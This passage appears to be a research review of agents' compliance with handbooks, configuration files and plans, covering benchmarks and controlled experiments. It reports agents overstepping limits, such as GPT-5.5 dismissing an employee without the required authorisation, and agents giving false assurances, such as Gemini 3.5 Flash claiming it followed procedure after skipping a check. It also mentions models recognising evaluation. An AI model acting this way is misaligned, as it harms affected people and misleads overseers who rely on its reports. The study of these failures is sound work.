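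Small programs check 824 criteria against the final state of the files and services, with no model judge. Of these, 592 require an outcome and 232 prohibit one. In one task, for example, the agent must schedule three exit interviews, so a calendar that starts with 283 events must end with exactly 286. Each task has its own version of a handbook, with different thresholds or people in charge, so an agent cannot rely on a version it saw in training.

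The researchers ran each task four times with 30 configurations of 20 models. The table gives the ten highest-scoring models, each at its best setting. A run passes only if it meets every criterion.

| Model | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 15.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 13.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | 12.7% |
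| Kimi K3 | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.4% |

These scores, from July 2026, measure both task completion and obedience to the handbook. Long checklists also lower them. With about 13 criteria per task, an agent that met each one independently 92% of the time would score about the same as Fable 5. When the researchers allowed one failed criterion per run, Opus 4.8 rose to roughly 46% but GPT-5.5 only to about 32%. Their strict scores were nearly equal, so GPT-5.5's failed runs more often missed more than one criterion. Missing a single criterion can still be serious, for example if it is the approval required before a payment.

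Panavas and colleagues read the failed trajectories and found agents that ran a required check and then acted against the result. One handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. An email from a vice president, who was not one of the two, ordered the agent to dismiss an employee immediately. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial they examined. In one trial, it did so after searching for written authorisation from the two named people and finding none.

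In another task, any item over $5,000 needed a manager's approval. The only approval for a $7,500 item came from the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. Opus 4.8 looked up the account that posted the item, confused the analyst with the company's financial controller in its reasoning, and cleared the item. Panavas and colleagues count this as ignoring a check, though the model seems more to have misread it.

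Other agents skipped the check. A pharmacy's handbook prohibited submitting a request to an insurer if the patient's lab results were more than six months old. The results were one day past that limit, and the filename included their date. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the file, then reported that it had handled the case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure." Nearly every failed run ended with a similar assurance.

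The researchers conclude that a handbook influences an agent less the further the agent gets from reading it. Their examples are consistent with that, but the benchmark doesn't test it. No version of the tasks has a short policy, so the results can't separate the effect of a long document from the difficulty of the work. The benchmark also has no human baseline, so nobody knows how often an experienced employee would meet every criterion.

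### Figures from developers

The results tables in OctoBench, Harness-IF, ANCHOR and HANDBOOK.md do not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Developers also run their own tests. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two models trained for agentic coding, describes scoring task success and instruction following separately. Without specific training on following instructions, the models broke rules in the system message so often that more than half of the agentic training tasks earned no reward, regardless of code quality.

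OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the predecessor to GPT-6.2 Astra, gives a newer figure. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and measured how often they went beyond the target they had permission to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in ordinary use, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. This is a large improvement on one important limit, but the test does not cover the many smaller rules in a typical configuration file. Even for that limit, zero failures in 100 runs, for example, would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 3%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should also consider signs that the model can recognise when it is being evaluated.

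## Controlled experiments on when written rules stop being followed

In a benchmark, the tasks, rules and session lengths all vary together, so a low score doesn't show which of them made an agent miss a rule. An experiment can hold most of these constant and change one at a time. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (May 2026), McMillan did this across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, in which agents wrote or changed 16,050 functions.

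### One comment in every function

The configuration file told the agent to begin the body of every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`, and gave an internal audit system as the reason. The rule is deliberately trivial. Any agent can follow it, and a program can check compliance by parsing the changed code. Coincidence does not explain compliance, since agents working without a configuration file wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment.

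Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a small website template. McMillan varied four features: the file's length, the rule's position in it, the number of files holding the project's instructions, and whether a second file contradicted the rule by banning ordinary comments inside functions. He tested each version of the file 50 times, ten times on each of five tasks.

| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment |
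|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Place of the rule in a 250-line file | Line 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting instruction | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four features had a statistically detectable effect. Agents left out the comment roughly a third of the time, whatever the file looked like.

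A result like this can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too noisy to find one. For length and contradiction, McMillan supported the first reading with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with an effect and a model without one. The factors were 0.096 for length and 0.053 for contradiction, so the data favoured "no effect" by about 10 to 1 and 19 to 1. These ratios depend on how large an effect one expects beforehand, but they stayed above 4 to 1 under every assumption McMillan tried. The factor for length tests for a steady rise or fall, so it is weaker evidence against a peak in the middle, such as the small one at 250 lines.

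The results for the rule's position and the number of files have no such support and are only failures to detect a difference. McMillan writes that the design rules out effects above about 6 percentage points, but this seems too strong. The observed gap between the first and last positions was 5.9 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so the interval runs from about zero to almost 12 points. Putting an important rule at the top of the file takes no extra work, and on these data it may help.

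The experiment also covers a limited range. A 250-line file is two or three thousand tokens (the word fragments a model processes), which is short compared with the company handbooks in HANDBOOK.md.

### What did change the rate

The task mattered far more than the layout of the file. Agents marked 84.4% of functions when they built a button component, but only 45.1% when they reorganised an existing sidebar. The sidebar was the only task that consisted mainly of changing old code, but it also differed from the others in many other ways, so this result doesn't establish that agents forget rules more easily when they edit code than when they write it from scratch.

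Compliance also varied with the codebase and the model. With the same configuration file, Sonnet 4.6 marked 67.7% of functions in the website template and 56.7% in a larger analytics application. Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, marked 54.9% in the template. Opus 4.7 marked 82.0%, but it ran on a newer version of Claude Code with different reasoning settings, so the higher rate may not be due to the model. In 18 of its 100 sessions with a configuration file, Opus 4.7 asked a question and wrote no code.

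In about 10% of the sessions, the agent explicitly mentioned the instruction, but it still left the comment out of 28% of the functions it wrote in those sessions.

All of these rates apply only if the file reaches the model. Claude Code does not load AGENTS.md by default, so McMillan had to add an import line for the versions that used it. A rule may have no influence if it is in a file the agent has to open itself. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment by Yang, He and Zhou on open-source projects' policies for AI contributions. Without a reminder, agents opened the policy file in 12 of 347 runs.

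### The decline within a session

McMillan also ordered the functions by when the agent wrote them. On average, the odds that a function had the comment fell by about 5.6% with each additional function (odds ratio 0.944).

Odds are not the same as probability. A 90% chance of compliance means odds of 9 to 1, because the agent complies nine times for every time it doesn't. If the decline were constant, the odds at the *n*th function would be:

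odds(n) = odds(1) × 0.944ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose an agent starts at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. By the fifteenth function, 14 steps later, those odds have been multiplied by 0.944¹⁴, or about 0.446. They are now about 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. An agent that starts at 70% would drop further over the same 14 steps, to about 51%.

This calculation shows what the number means, but it doesn't predict what an agent will do, because the real decline was uneven. About two-thirds of the sessions with a configuration file contained at least one omission, and in half of those, the first came by the fourth function. After that first omission, agents marked 55% of the remaining functions. So a typical agent slipped early and then complied on and off, rather than obeying for a long time and gradually forgetting.

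The decline also depended on the task. The odds ratio per function was 0.831 for the analytics page, 0.955 for the sidebar, and 1.005 for a login system, which is no decline. If all three started at 90%, these ratios would give about 40%, 83% and 91% at the fifteenth function, so an average slope would not describe any of the tasks well.

McMillan noticed the pattern while inspecting the data and had not planned to test it, so it needs a new experiment. It also appeared in the larger codebase and with Opus 4.6, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. The cause is unclear because later functions also differed from earlier ones in size and position in the file, and the data can't separate those differences from the effect of having written more code. Several theories of long-context decline would predict some kind of fall, but they would also have to explain what happened with the login system.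 Each session ran from a single prompt, whereas in ordinary use a developer keeps replying and the software may condense the conversation. McMillan recommends repeating the rule during the session but did not test this, although other researchers have tried periodic reminders of a plan.

Real commits show a different pattern. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from configuration files against commits made by coding agents. Average compliance was 59.8%, close to McMillan's figure, but agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every applicable commit and 37.3% in none. About 8% fell in between. This split is probably due in part to arithmetic, since an instruction that applies to a single commit can only score 0% or 100%. Still, the split suggests that much of the variation in practice is between rules. If an agent ignores a rule, it may be one the agent never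 follows, in which case shorter sessions would not help.

### Whether configuration files help with the task

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether configuration files help agents write working code. It used 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent worked on each task without a file, with the developers' file, and with a file generated by the agent's own set-up command. The table gives the share of tasks in which the final code passed all the tests.

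| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 points and the generated files lowered it by about 2, averaged over the four models. Neither change was statistically significant, but the gap of about 4 points between the two kinds of file was. On another 300 tasks from well-known projects, where the researchers could test only generated files, success fell by half a point.

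Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% in the well-known projects and 23% in the lesser-known ones. The developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

The files changed how agents worked. Agents used the Python package manager uv 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests, searched more and read more files, which accounts for much of the added cost. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the sections on testing from the generated files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 16% to 21%, with no significant change in success.

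One likely reason for the lack of benefit is that the generated files repeat what the agent can find elsewhere. Project overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps. When the researchers deleted all other documentation, the generated files raised success by 2.7 points. As in McMillan's experiment, file length made no clear difference.

In an earlier version of the study, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder. That may be true, and GPT-5.2 did generate more reasoning text when it had a file. But the revised results are clearer evidence of higher costs than of lower success rates.

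Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result with newer models, on 15 tasks for Sonnet 4.6 and 17 for GPT-5.5. With the project's context file in the prompt, the success rate went from 53.3% to 55.6% for Sonnet and from 58.8% to 56.9% for GPT-5.5. The experiment was so small that it would miss even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time, so it adds little by itself. The near misses are more informative. According to Khatri, the agents usually had the facts they needed but made a mistake in designing the code or connecting its parts, which a general guide to the project would not have prevented.

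A file can still change how an agent works. One of Khatri's projects had a file warning that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes. Sonnet ran the full set 3.67 times per session without the warning and 2.44 times with it. This comparison covers only four tasks, and Khatri made it after seeing the data.

Neither study tested a file that supplied the one fact a particular task depends on. In the shop example, a line explaining that `format_price` expects dollars could prevent the bad repair even if a general style guide did not help.

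### Changes of manner in long sessions

McMillan's sessions were short compared with those in daily work. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, collected 57 real sessions with up to 2,484 user messages each, but they measured the model's manner and barely examined whether it followed the project's rules.

They copied the context at various points in a session and asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model that often says it has no preferences in a fresh conversation might choose Python and enthuse about it after a long coding session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual manner of an AI assistant. To rule out length alone as the cause of the difference, the researchers compared these scores with scores after meaningless filler text of the same length.

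On one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real conversation than after the filler. The size of the shift is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.165 points lower on average, but when Ding, Yu and colleagues had five judge models score the answers, the average shift was up with some judges and down with others. In tests of models from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

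A model seems to pick up the tone of a coding conversation early and keep it. The shift was already there at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. When the software condensed the conversation, the average gap changed by only 0.03 points. Text from an unrelated coding session also produced a similar shift. These results don't fit a gradual loss of character as the context fills up.

A smaller test came closer to measuring whether models follow rules. The researchers told models to return one shell command with no introduction or formatting. Four Anthropic models broke this rule more often after the coding session than after filler. Most other models kept to the format, though some wrote far longer answers, and many newer models complied almost every time. The rule was the newest item in the context, so the result doesn't directly apply to rules in a configuration file.

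Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, measured whether agents kept following rules over a series of requests. They found that agents were more likely to break a standing rule that conflicted with a value such as security or privacy, and that pressure from the surrounding project and longer sessions tended to increase the effect. Some of the broken rules required less secure behavior, so breaking a rule was not always the worse outcome.

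### Obedience to wrong instructions

Most of these experiments count obedience as success. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues tested a case where obedience counts as failure in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, released in July 2026. They gave five models 538 short Python programs, each with a bug. Each model attempted every program three times, once with a correct diagnosis of the bug, once with a confident diagnosis that blamed the wrong part of the code, and once with no diagnosis.

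| Model | All tests passed, correct diagnosis | All tests passed, wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96.3% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.1% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5 | 86.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73.8% | 58.2% |

In one program, a method's name was misspelt, so every call to it crashed. The wrong diagnosis blamed the method for turning right. Qwen3-Coder rewrote that method and left the misspelling alone, and the program passed 5 of its 99 tests. With the correct diagnosis, the model fixed the name, but the program still passed only 30 tests, so following the wrong diagnosis was not the only cause of the failures.

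Jaiswal and colleagues call the behaviour "blind obedience" because, when they later asked the models whether the wrong diagnoses were right, the models overwhelmingly said no. The drop in the table overstates this behaviour, because a correct diagnosis also tells the model where the bug is, so it is fairer to compare a wrong diagnosis with none. The researchers write that a wrong diagnosis was worse than none, but in their chart caption they limit this to the three open models (Kimi, GLM and Qwen).

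Calling the obedience "blind" is also an overstatement. Every model repaired more than half of the programs despite the wrong diagnosis, so it must often have looked beyond the place it was told to change. The experiment also collected only code, so a model had no way to report a problem with the diagnosis.

The researchers then took the programs that the wrong diagnosis had made worse and gave the models up to five more wrong diagnoses, each with a failing test as evidence against it. Most of the programs still failed. Next, the models had five attempts to repair the damaged code without outside instruction, and most programs stayed broken. Models had done better at repairing original bugs by the same method, and Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the difference to the damage.

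That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two groups contained different programs. The model had already failed several times on the programs in the damaged group, so they may have been harder. The researchers call the damage "irrecoverable", but they did not try starting again from the original program. They also report that more reasoning did not help, but each answer was limited to 5,000 tokens, and models often used them all on reasoning before producing any code.

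These were single functions, and the models could not explore a project or choose which tests to run. Xu and Wu tested full coding agents with outdated configuration files. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that these agents followed the outdated file over the current code in about 90% of choices, unless the researchers added a sentence to prevent it. McMillan's agents followed a correct and trivial rule in about 64% of functions. The two rates measure different things, but together they make it hard to describe an agent as simply obedient or disobedient, since an agent can follow a file that is wrong about the code and still omit a required one-line comment by the fourth function.

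## Whether agents follow a plan they are given

An agent has to do more to follow a plan than to follow a rule like McMillan's one-line comment, because a plan sets out several activities in order and each may take many steps. In *From Plan to Action*, first released in April 2026, Liu and colleagues measured how closely agents keep to the usual four-phase plan for fixing a bug. They then altered the plan and recorded how the agents' actions and success rates changed.

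All the agents ran in SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold that puts such a plan in its system prompt. The four models, from 2024 and 2025, were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and Devstral-small, a small coding model. Most of the tasks, 497, came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues that people have checked. Another 31 came from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The study covered eight settings.

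| Setting | What the prompt told the agent to do |
|---|---|
| Standard plan | Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate |
| No plan | Resolve the issue, with no steps given |
| No reproduction | Navigate, patch, validate |
| No validation | Navigate, reproduce, patch |
| Existing tests added | Run existing tests, then the standard plan, then existing tests again |
| Summary added | The standard plan, then a summary of the changes |
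| Reordered | Navigate, patch, reproduce, validate |
| Reminder | The standard plan, repeated every five steps |

The study covers 21,120 trajectories, which matches three runs of the standard plan and one run of every other setting for each model and task.

### How software turns actions into phases

Navigation covers searching for and reading files. Reproduction and validation both use tests that the agent writes. SWE-agent's prompt also includes an instruction to think about edge cases, but this is not a separate phase.

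A program assigned the actions in each trajectory to phases, using a method from Liu, Chen and colleagues' *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025), which shares several authors with the plan study. Opening a source file is usually navigation. Running a Python script is harder to classify, because the agent could be using it to look for the bug or to check the fix, so the program also uses the agent's earlier actions. A new test counts as reproduction if the agent has not yet edited the application's code, and as validation if it has. Running a test that was already in the repository counts as regression testing, which is outside the standard plan.

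The result is a short string of letters. In one successful run, DeepSeek-R1 opened the faulty file (N), spent two steps on a failing test (R R), edited the file (P), spent three steps on a broader test (V V V), edited the file again for edge cases (P), and reran the test (V).

To check the labels, two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's answers. Agreement was almost perfect, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.99 (1 is complete agreement). But the sample was easy, because it consisted of the first navigation, reproduction, patch and validation action from 20 trajectories per model. It therefore contained no actions outside the plan and no trajectories that had skipped a phase, which are the cases that lower a compliance score.

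The labels also depend more on an action's timing than its purpose. An agent that writes a test before its first edit is labeled as reproducing the bug even if the test is unrelated to it.

### The compliance formulas

Liu and colleagues score each run in three ways and combine the results. In the formulas below, Φ is the set of phases in the plan, S is the set of phases that appear in the run, and vertical bars mean "the number of".

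phase compliance = |Φ ∩ S| / |Φ|

order compliance = LIS(i₁, …, iₘ) / m

phase fidelity = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ S|

plan compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at least once. Phase fidelity falls when the agent does something outside the plan. For order compliance, m is the number of planned phases and i₁ to iₘ are the steps at which they first appear. LIS stands for "longest increasing subsequence", and its length here is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned order.

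In one of the paper's examples, the agent wrote and rewrote a reproduction test before reading the code. Navigation first appeared at step 5, reproduction at step 1, patching at step 8 and validation at step 10. The longest increasing subsequence of 5, 1, 8, 10 has three members (1, 8, 10), so order compliance is 3/4. The patch did not fix the bug.

In another example, the agent navigated, patched the code and submitted the patch, which also failed. It carried out two of the four planned phases, so phase compliance is 0.5. The two were in the right order, but the formula divides by all four planned phases, so order compliance is also 0.5. Nothing fell outside the plan, so fidelity is 1. Overall compliance is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

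The same calculation gives these scores for other simple runs:

| What the agent did | Plan compliance |
|---|---|
| All four phases in order, plus one kind of activity outside the plan | 0.93 |
| All four phases, but reproduction before navigation | 0.91 |
| Navigation, patch and validation | 0.83 |
| Navigation and patch | 0.63 |
| Navigation only | 0.40 |

The agent that scored 0.63 never ran a test, though its score might suggest that it mostly followed the plan. Even an agent that reads a few files and gives up scores 0.40. The three separate scores are more informative than the overall score, but they overlap because a missing phase lowers both phase compliance and order compliance.

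The score is also a poor guide to whether the work was good. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* describes two runs on the same Django bug that produced almost the same correct patch. Devstral-small wrote a reproduction test and ran it on the finished patch. DeepSeek-V3 read the code, made one edit and submitted it without running anything. Its run would score 0.63, the same as the failed run above.

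An agent can also get a perfect score while caught in a local-fix trap, because the formulas use only the first appearance of each phase. An agent that patches and tests the same wrong idea thirty times can score 1.

### How closely agents kept to the standard plan

Devstral-small carried out the four phases in order in most runs, but it also did a lot outside the plan. DeepSeek-V3 had a phase fidelity of 0.99 but often skipped phases or changed their order. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction, although it followed the plan more closely on harder tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance. Both DeepSeek models often wrote a test before looking at the code.

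Nearly all the activity outside the plan seems to have been running the repository's existing tests. When Liu and colleagues added this step to the plan, average phase fidelity rose to 1.00 for every model. Running those tests is good practice, and the default prompt of OpenHands, another scaffold, includes an instruction to do so. An agent that runs them under the standard plan breaks no rule, but its score still falls. The researchers conclude that the plan is incomplete.

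The runs also varied greatly in length but little in compliance. Devstral-small took 86 distinct actions per task on average, GPT-5 mini 38, and the DeepSeek models 14 or 15. The correlation between these measures of length or complexity and plan compliance was at most 0.2, so a long or repetitive run has not necessarily departed from the plan.

Success varied considerably even when the plan stayed the same. Over three runs of the standard plan, GPT-5 mini got the same result each time on 401 of the 497 tasks, DeepSeek-V3 on 323, Devstral-small on 308 and DeepSeek-R1 on 287. DeepSeek-R1's result therefore changed between runs on more than four in ten tasks. McNemar's test, which checks whether more tasks changed in one direction than in the other, also showed significant differences between the runs. Chance alone would seldom produce such differences between identical runs, so something else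 may have varied too, such as the service that hosted the models. A difference of a few tasks between two plans is therefore weak evidence that one plan works better.

### What agents do without a plan

An agent can appear to follow a plan because it would have worked the same way without one. To test for this, Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the prompt and told the agent only to change the code to meet the issue's requirements.

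Devstral-small still went through all four phases in most runs. GPT-5 mini did some of them but often skipped reproduction. The DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched. The researchers attribute these habits to training. This is likely, because the models behaved differently in the same scaffold with the same prompt.

Devstral-small's high compliance with the standard plan is therefore weak evidence that it follows plans. Huang and colleagues had the same problem with rules that match an agent's default behaviour. A better measure is how much an agent's behaviour changes when the plan changes. The DeepSeek models complied less than Devstral-small, but the plan changed their behaviour more, since they wrote and ran tests more often with it than without it.

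All four models solved fewer tasks without a plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, and larger for the DeepSeek models, especially DeepSeek-R1. The plan thus helped most with models that did not already work as it described, even though they followed it less completely. Without the plan, these models explored less before submitting a patch. Most of the tasks that an agent solved only with the plan were of medium difficulty.

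### Why an incomplete plan can be worse than none

Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini could both write reproduction tests without being told to. But when the plan left out the reproduction phase, they wrote them less consistently than with no plan at all. Their success rates also fell notably with this three-phase plan, whereas removing the whole plan had lowered them only slightly.

One possible reason is that an agent given a plan that omits reproduction may take the list as complete and treat that step as unnecessary, whereas an agent with no plan relies on its usual way of working. The same could happen with a configuration file that lists only some checks, although the study did not test that.

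Leaving validation out of the plan hurt GPT-5 mini's performance badly. The model normally used validation to find and revise bad patches. Without this phase, it submitted patches too early. The performance of DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip validation when it had no plan, dropped only slightly.

Devstral-small's performance fell less when the plan left out validation than when it left out reproduction. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign of contamination, meaning that the model had seen the benchmark's tasks or solutions in training and so could write correct patches without checking them. A simpler explanation is that the model kept checking its patches even though the plan didn't include validation. Its phase fidelity with this plan was 0.63 in solved runs. With three planned phases, that corresponds to nearly two kinds of unplanned activity per run, which could well be validation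 and running the existing tests.

The researchers conclude that a bad, incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. The best evidence comes from GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small. DeepSeek-R1's success also fell sharply when reproduction was removed from the plan, but this had little to do with planning. It produced malformed tool calls in 349 tasks, for example by writing a call as ordinary text, and the scaffold stopped many runs after repeated errors.

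### Adding, moving and repeating phases

Liu and colleagues also tried adding sensible steps to the plan. When it told agents to run existing tests at the start and the end, success barely changed for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which often ran those tests without being told to. GPT-5 mini ran them first, as instructed, while Devstral-small tended to read the code before running them.

DeepSeek-V3 did worse with this plan and carried out just over half of the six phases on average. The researchers think that long test output at the start led it to focus on setting up the test environment instead of finding the bug. That would fit the agent loop, since the output enters the context before the model has read any of the code. The result also suggests that advice that helps one model can distract another.

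Adding a final summary step to the plan had little effect on three models. Devstral-small carried out 99% of the five planned phases in its solved runs, so it could add a step when told to. DeepSeek-R1 again did badly, with malformed tool calls in 413 tasks. Writing a summary after the repair cannot interfere with the repair, so the likely cause is sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded short-term results, but did not test this. Its results under the altered plans are best left out of any general conclusion about planning.

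The reordered plan put patching the code before writing a reproduction test. Devstral-small kept writing the test first. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to patching, as the plan required, but it did the same with no plan. DeepSeek-V3 solved 196 tasks (39.4%) under the reordered plan and 191 (38.4%) under the standard one. This lead disappeared on the 323 tasks where its results had been stable. It solved 38.0% of those under the reordered plan and 38.3% under the standard one, a difference of about one task.

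The researchers interpret this as agents choosing effective workflows over the prescribed order. Habit would explain Devstral-small's behaviour equally well. Its success rate also fell moderately under the reordered plan, even though it kept its usual order. The scores for this setting may also understate compliance. If the program used its ordinary rule, it would have labelled every new test after the patch as validation, and an agent that followed the plan exactly would have appeared to skip reproduction.

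The last change was to repeat the standard plan every five steps. It was the only change in the study that helped all four models solve more tasks, and the improvement remained on the tasks with stable results. The reminders are easy to add to a scaffold.

It is less clear why repeating the plan helped. The researchers argue that an instruction at the start of the context loses influence as the conversation grows, and that repeating it restores that influence. But plan compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three models. DeepSeek-V3 had some of the shortest trajectories, so the plan had the least time to lose influence. Devstral-small had some of the longest, but it already followed nearly all the phases in order and had little room to improve on that measure.

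The reminders may have improved the work within each phase, which the score does not measure. They may also have helped simply by bringing the model back to its task. Testing a reminder without a plan, such as a repeat of the original issue, would help separate these explanations.

### Whether compliance causes success

Under the standard plan, runs that fixed the bug had higher compliance overall. The difference was statistically significant for two of the four models, and absent or reversed for the other two. Results under the altered plans were similarly mixed. Each cell in the table gives the average plan compliance of runs that solved the task, followed by the average for runs that didn't.

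| Plan | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Devstral-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reproduction | 0.88, 0.87 | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.80, 0.76 |
| No validation | 0.72, 0.72 | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.68, 0.46 | 0.83, 0.83 |
| Existing tests added | 0.79, 0.82 | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.65, 0.34 | 0.91, 0.89 |
| Summary added | 0.76, 0.73 | 0.81, 0.78 | 0.68, 0.44 | 0.92, 0.89 |

Only DeepSeek-R1 has a large gap, and its malformed tool calls probably explain most of it. When a run stops after a few errors, it misses several phases and leaves the bug unfixed, so the errors cause both the low compliance and the failure, and neither causes the other.

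Task difficulty can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely on harder tasks, which it was also less likely to solve. Its failed runs could therefore have higher average compliance than its successful ones, even if following the plan helped on every task. Comparing repeated runs on the same task would be fairer because the difficulty would not change.

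The experiments with altered plans avoid some of these problems, since the researchers chose which plan each agent received. They are good evidence that the text of the plan affects success, but they do not show that the benefit comes from following it. The DeepSeek models' success fell most when the plan was removed, even though they had followed it less closely, and reminders helped three models without raising their compliance.

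Following the plan seems to have caused some failures. Without a plan, GPT-5 mini solved 34 tasks that it had not solved with the standard plan. Devstral-small solved 28 such tasks, DeepSeek-V3 23 and DeepSeek-R1 11. When the researchers counted only tasks whose results had been stable under the standard plan, these numbers fell to 4, 16, 4 and 7, respectively.

The trajectories followed a consistent pattern. The standard plan told the agent to write a test that reproduced the bug, and the agent wrote an incorrect one. It then patched the code, ran the bad test, saw it fail and patched the code again, without success. With no plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The agent with the plan fell into a local-fix trap while following its instructions. The visible error came from the test, so no correct change to the application could make that test pass.

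It's hard to know how common this is, because some of the tasks that counted as stable failures could have been solved with the standard plan on another attempt. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task in any one run will fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512), and the task will then count as a stable failure. If the agent solves it in a single run without a plan, that may be luck. The pattern in the trajectories makes luck a less convincing explanation, but repeated runs without a plan would be needed to rule it out.

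Contamination is another possibility. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model with no plan may reproduce a patch it saw in training, while the instruction to write a test first leads it to a different approach. If so, the plan would look harmful only because it interfered with recall. But a model can also understand a bug well enough to fix it and still write a bad test, since writing such tests is itself difficult. It is hard to tell the two cases apart from the trajectories.

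### Harder tasks and stronger models

To reduce the effect of contamination, the researchers repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, whose creators used licensing restrictions to limit overlap with training data. Plan compliance on these tasks was 13% lower on average across the agents. They gave up on reproduction tests early and often went back and forth between navigation and patching without reaching validation. When they did check a patch, they tended to run existing tests instead of writing new ones.

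This result is based on only 31 tasks. The researchers started with 266 Python tasks and kept those that at least one of the four models had solved under the standard plan. This was reasonable, because comparing success rates near zero would reveal little, but it favours the standard plan. Some of the successes used to select tasks were probably lucky, so a different plan would tend to look worse on the same tasks even if it were equally good.

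The lower compliance could be due to less contamination, harder tasks, or both. The researchers suggest that a plan as general as "navigate, reproduce, patch, validate" may no longer help much when the hard part is deciding what to look for.

A more specific plan might work better. In *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (Hayashi, Pang and colleagues, 2025), the agent tries to fix the bug, condenses that attempt into a short plan that includes its limitations, then tries again with the plan in its context. This raised success on SWE-bench Verified with several models. But the gain does not show how closely the agent followed the plan, because the agent also gets a second attempt and keeps what it learned from the first.

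The four models in the plan study were also weak at these tasks. Together they solved 31 of the 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, or about 12%. In *Reference Tables*, which the software company nilenso compiled, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone solved 43.7% of 730 SWE-bench Pro tasks in SWE-agent, and GPT-5 solved 36.3%. Both of these models are now more than a year old. The median run took 78 steps for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 53 for GPT-5, so an agent that can solve more of these tasks may also have to follow a plan for longer.

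More capable agents do not necessarily follow instructions more closely. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* found significant differences between coding agents in how well they followed configuration files, and in McMillan's experiment Opus 4.6 left out the required comment more often than the less capable Sonnet 4.6. A stronger model may follow a plan more reliably, or it may stick more firmly to its own habits. Researchers would have to repeat the experiments with altered plans on newer models to tell which, because a model could score high on the standard plan either by following it or by working from habit.

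## What happens when a model repairs its own code repeatedly

Some agents in the plan study wrote a faulty test and then repeatedly patched the application to make the test pass. They were working in whole repositories, where a failure can have many causes. Researchers have mostly studied repeated repair on single short programs, which a model writes, software tests, and the model revises. This leaves out finding the right code in a large project, but it makes every attempt easy to score.

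Adnan, Xu and Kuhn (2025), in *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation*, describe a typical loop, which they named PyCapsule:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a program.
2. Ordinary software runs the program against the tests in an isolated container.
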